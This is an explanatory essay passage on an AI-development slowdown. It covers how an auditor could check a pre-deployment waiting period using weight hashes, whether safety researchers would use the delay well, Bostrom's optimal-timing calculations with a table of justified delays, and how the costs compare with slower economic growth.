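annawang's version of the waiting period would leave a record that an outsider could check. Before using a new model internally, a company would send an auditor its hash, a short code calculated from the exact weights. The waiting period would start on that day. If the company used different weights, they would produce a different hash, so it couldn't file an early version and then put a better one to work. A hash doesn't reveal whether somebody is secretly using the model before the wait is over, however. To find out, the auditor would need records of what the company's computers are running, which again requires access.

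### Whether people would use the time well

Even if everyone obeys a slowdown, it helps only if safety researchers make progress during it. Amodei would use the time for more careful operations, alignment, interpretability and longer testing. A reader of his November essay noted in the comments on StanislavKrym's post that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. This slows capabilities work and speeds up safety work.

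A delay of 126 days would give the roughly 600 technical safety researchers counted last year about 200 more researcher-years, or about a seventh of the work they would otherwise do in 30 months. The extra time could decide the outcome of a project close to completion, or let a company test a model properly instead of hurrying. But if alignment needs a theory that is many years away, neither 126 days nor two years will be enough. Lifland sees no sign that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI. Amodei has not explained in detail why he is more optimistic.

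### How long a delay is worth its cost

In his 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tries to calculate how long to delay superintelligence. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will die without the operation. Everyone alive today will eventually die, and a friendly superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. Waiting makes a catastrophe less likely, but some people will die before any cure arrives.

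In his simplest calculation, people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy young adult, they could expect about 1,400 years. Building it now rather than never would therefore increase average remaining life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe was below about 97 percent (1 − 40 ÷ 1,400).

This threshold falls sharply if waiting makes superintelligence safer. Suppose that people die at a constant rate of one in 40 per year until superintelligence arrives, and that safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by the same proportion every year. A year's wait costs a fortieth of the population its chance of a very long life, and makes that life more likely for everyone else. With Bostrom's two life expectancies, the most years of life come from waiting until the risk has fallen to

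34 ÷ (35 + 1,400 × *r*),

where *r* is −log(1 − yearly reduction in risk). If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, for example, people should wait until it is below about 19 percent. The best delays are as follows.

| Risk of catastrophe now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2 years 7 months |
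| 50% | None | 9 years 4 months | 3 years 11 months |
| 80% | 14 years 4 months | 13 years 10 months | 4 years 7 months |

A higher starting risk always justifies waiting at least as long as a lower one. Faster safety progress can lengthen or shorten the justified wait. If research barely reduces the risk, waiting mostly leads to more deaths, and if research reduces it very quickly, a few years are enough. Bostrom's fuller models also account for quality of life and give less weight to years in the distant future. This discounting makes waiting more attractive, because most of AI's benefit would come in those years, while giving priority to the worst off makes waiting less attractive.

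The best time to pause also depends on when safety research reduces the risk fastest. If researchers learn most from a finished system, they should build it quickly and then wait briefly before deploying it fully. Bostrom favors this course for many parameter settings in his models, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A waiting period before an AI model starts doing research applies the same idea on a smaller scale.

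The most important criticism of the calculation is that it counts only people alive now. Someone who also counts future generations will accept a far longer delay, because extinction would prevent all those future lives and a delay would prevent few of them. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom himself calculated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. The 2026 paper states its restriction in the subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, but a reader who rejects the restriction has no reason to adopt delays as short as those in the table.

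The calculation also assumes that people can't have long lives until superintelligence arrives. If present AI, or the TED-AI of Plan A, could cure many diseases during the slowdown, fewer people would die waiting, and even someone who counted only existing people could accept a longer delay.

### Compared with slower economic growth

This close to the forecast dates, slowing AI development directly gains far more time for what it costs than slowing economic growth, which Yudkowsky discussed in 2013. In the simple model of his argument, with 2 units of capability effort left, growth of 1 percent instead of 4 percent delays dangerous AI by about three weeks and leaves the economy about 6 percent smaller by then than it would have been. Halving AI capability effort while the economy keeps growing at 4 percent delays dangerous AI by about 21 months.

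Under the targeted slowdown, AI companies lose revenue, and patients wait longer for treatments that better AI might have found. But people can keep using existing AI. Semafor's *View* argues that even if frontier development stopped today, current models could support years of growth once there are enough data centers to run them. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers," and in the Plan A scenario the economy grows faster than any economy ever has.

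Slower economic growth also shrinks the budgets of the donors and governments that pay for safety research. A slowdown aimed at AI does not shrink those budgets, though safety teams at AI companies could still lose funding as their companies' revenue falls.

The two kinds of slowdown also add time at different stages. Much of the time gained from slow growth comes before there are advanced models to study, so it mostly helps theorists. A slowdown that begins now also helps experimental researchers, who have models worth testing. But it requires agreement and enforcement, and if rivals refuse to join, the countries and companies that slow down bear the disadvantages alone.
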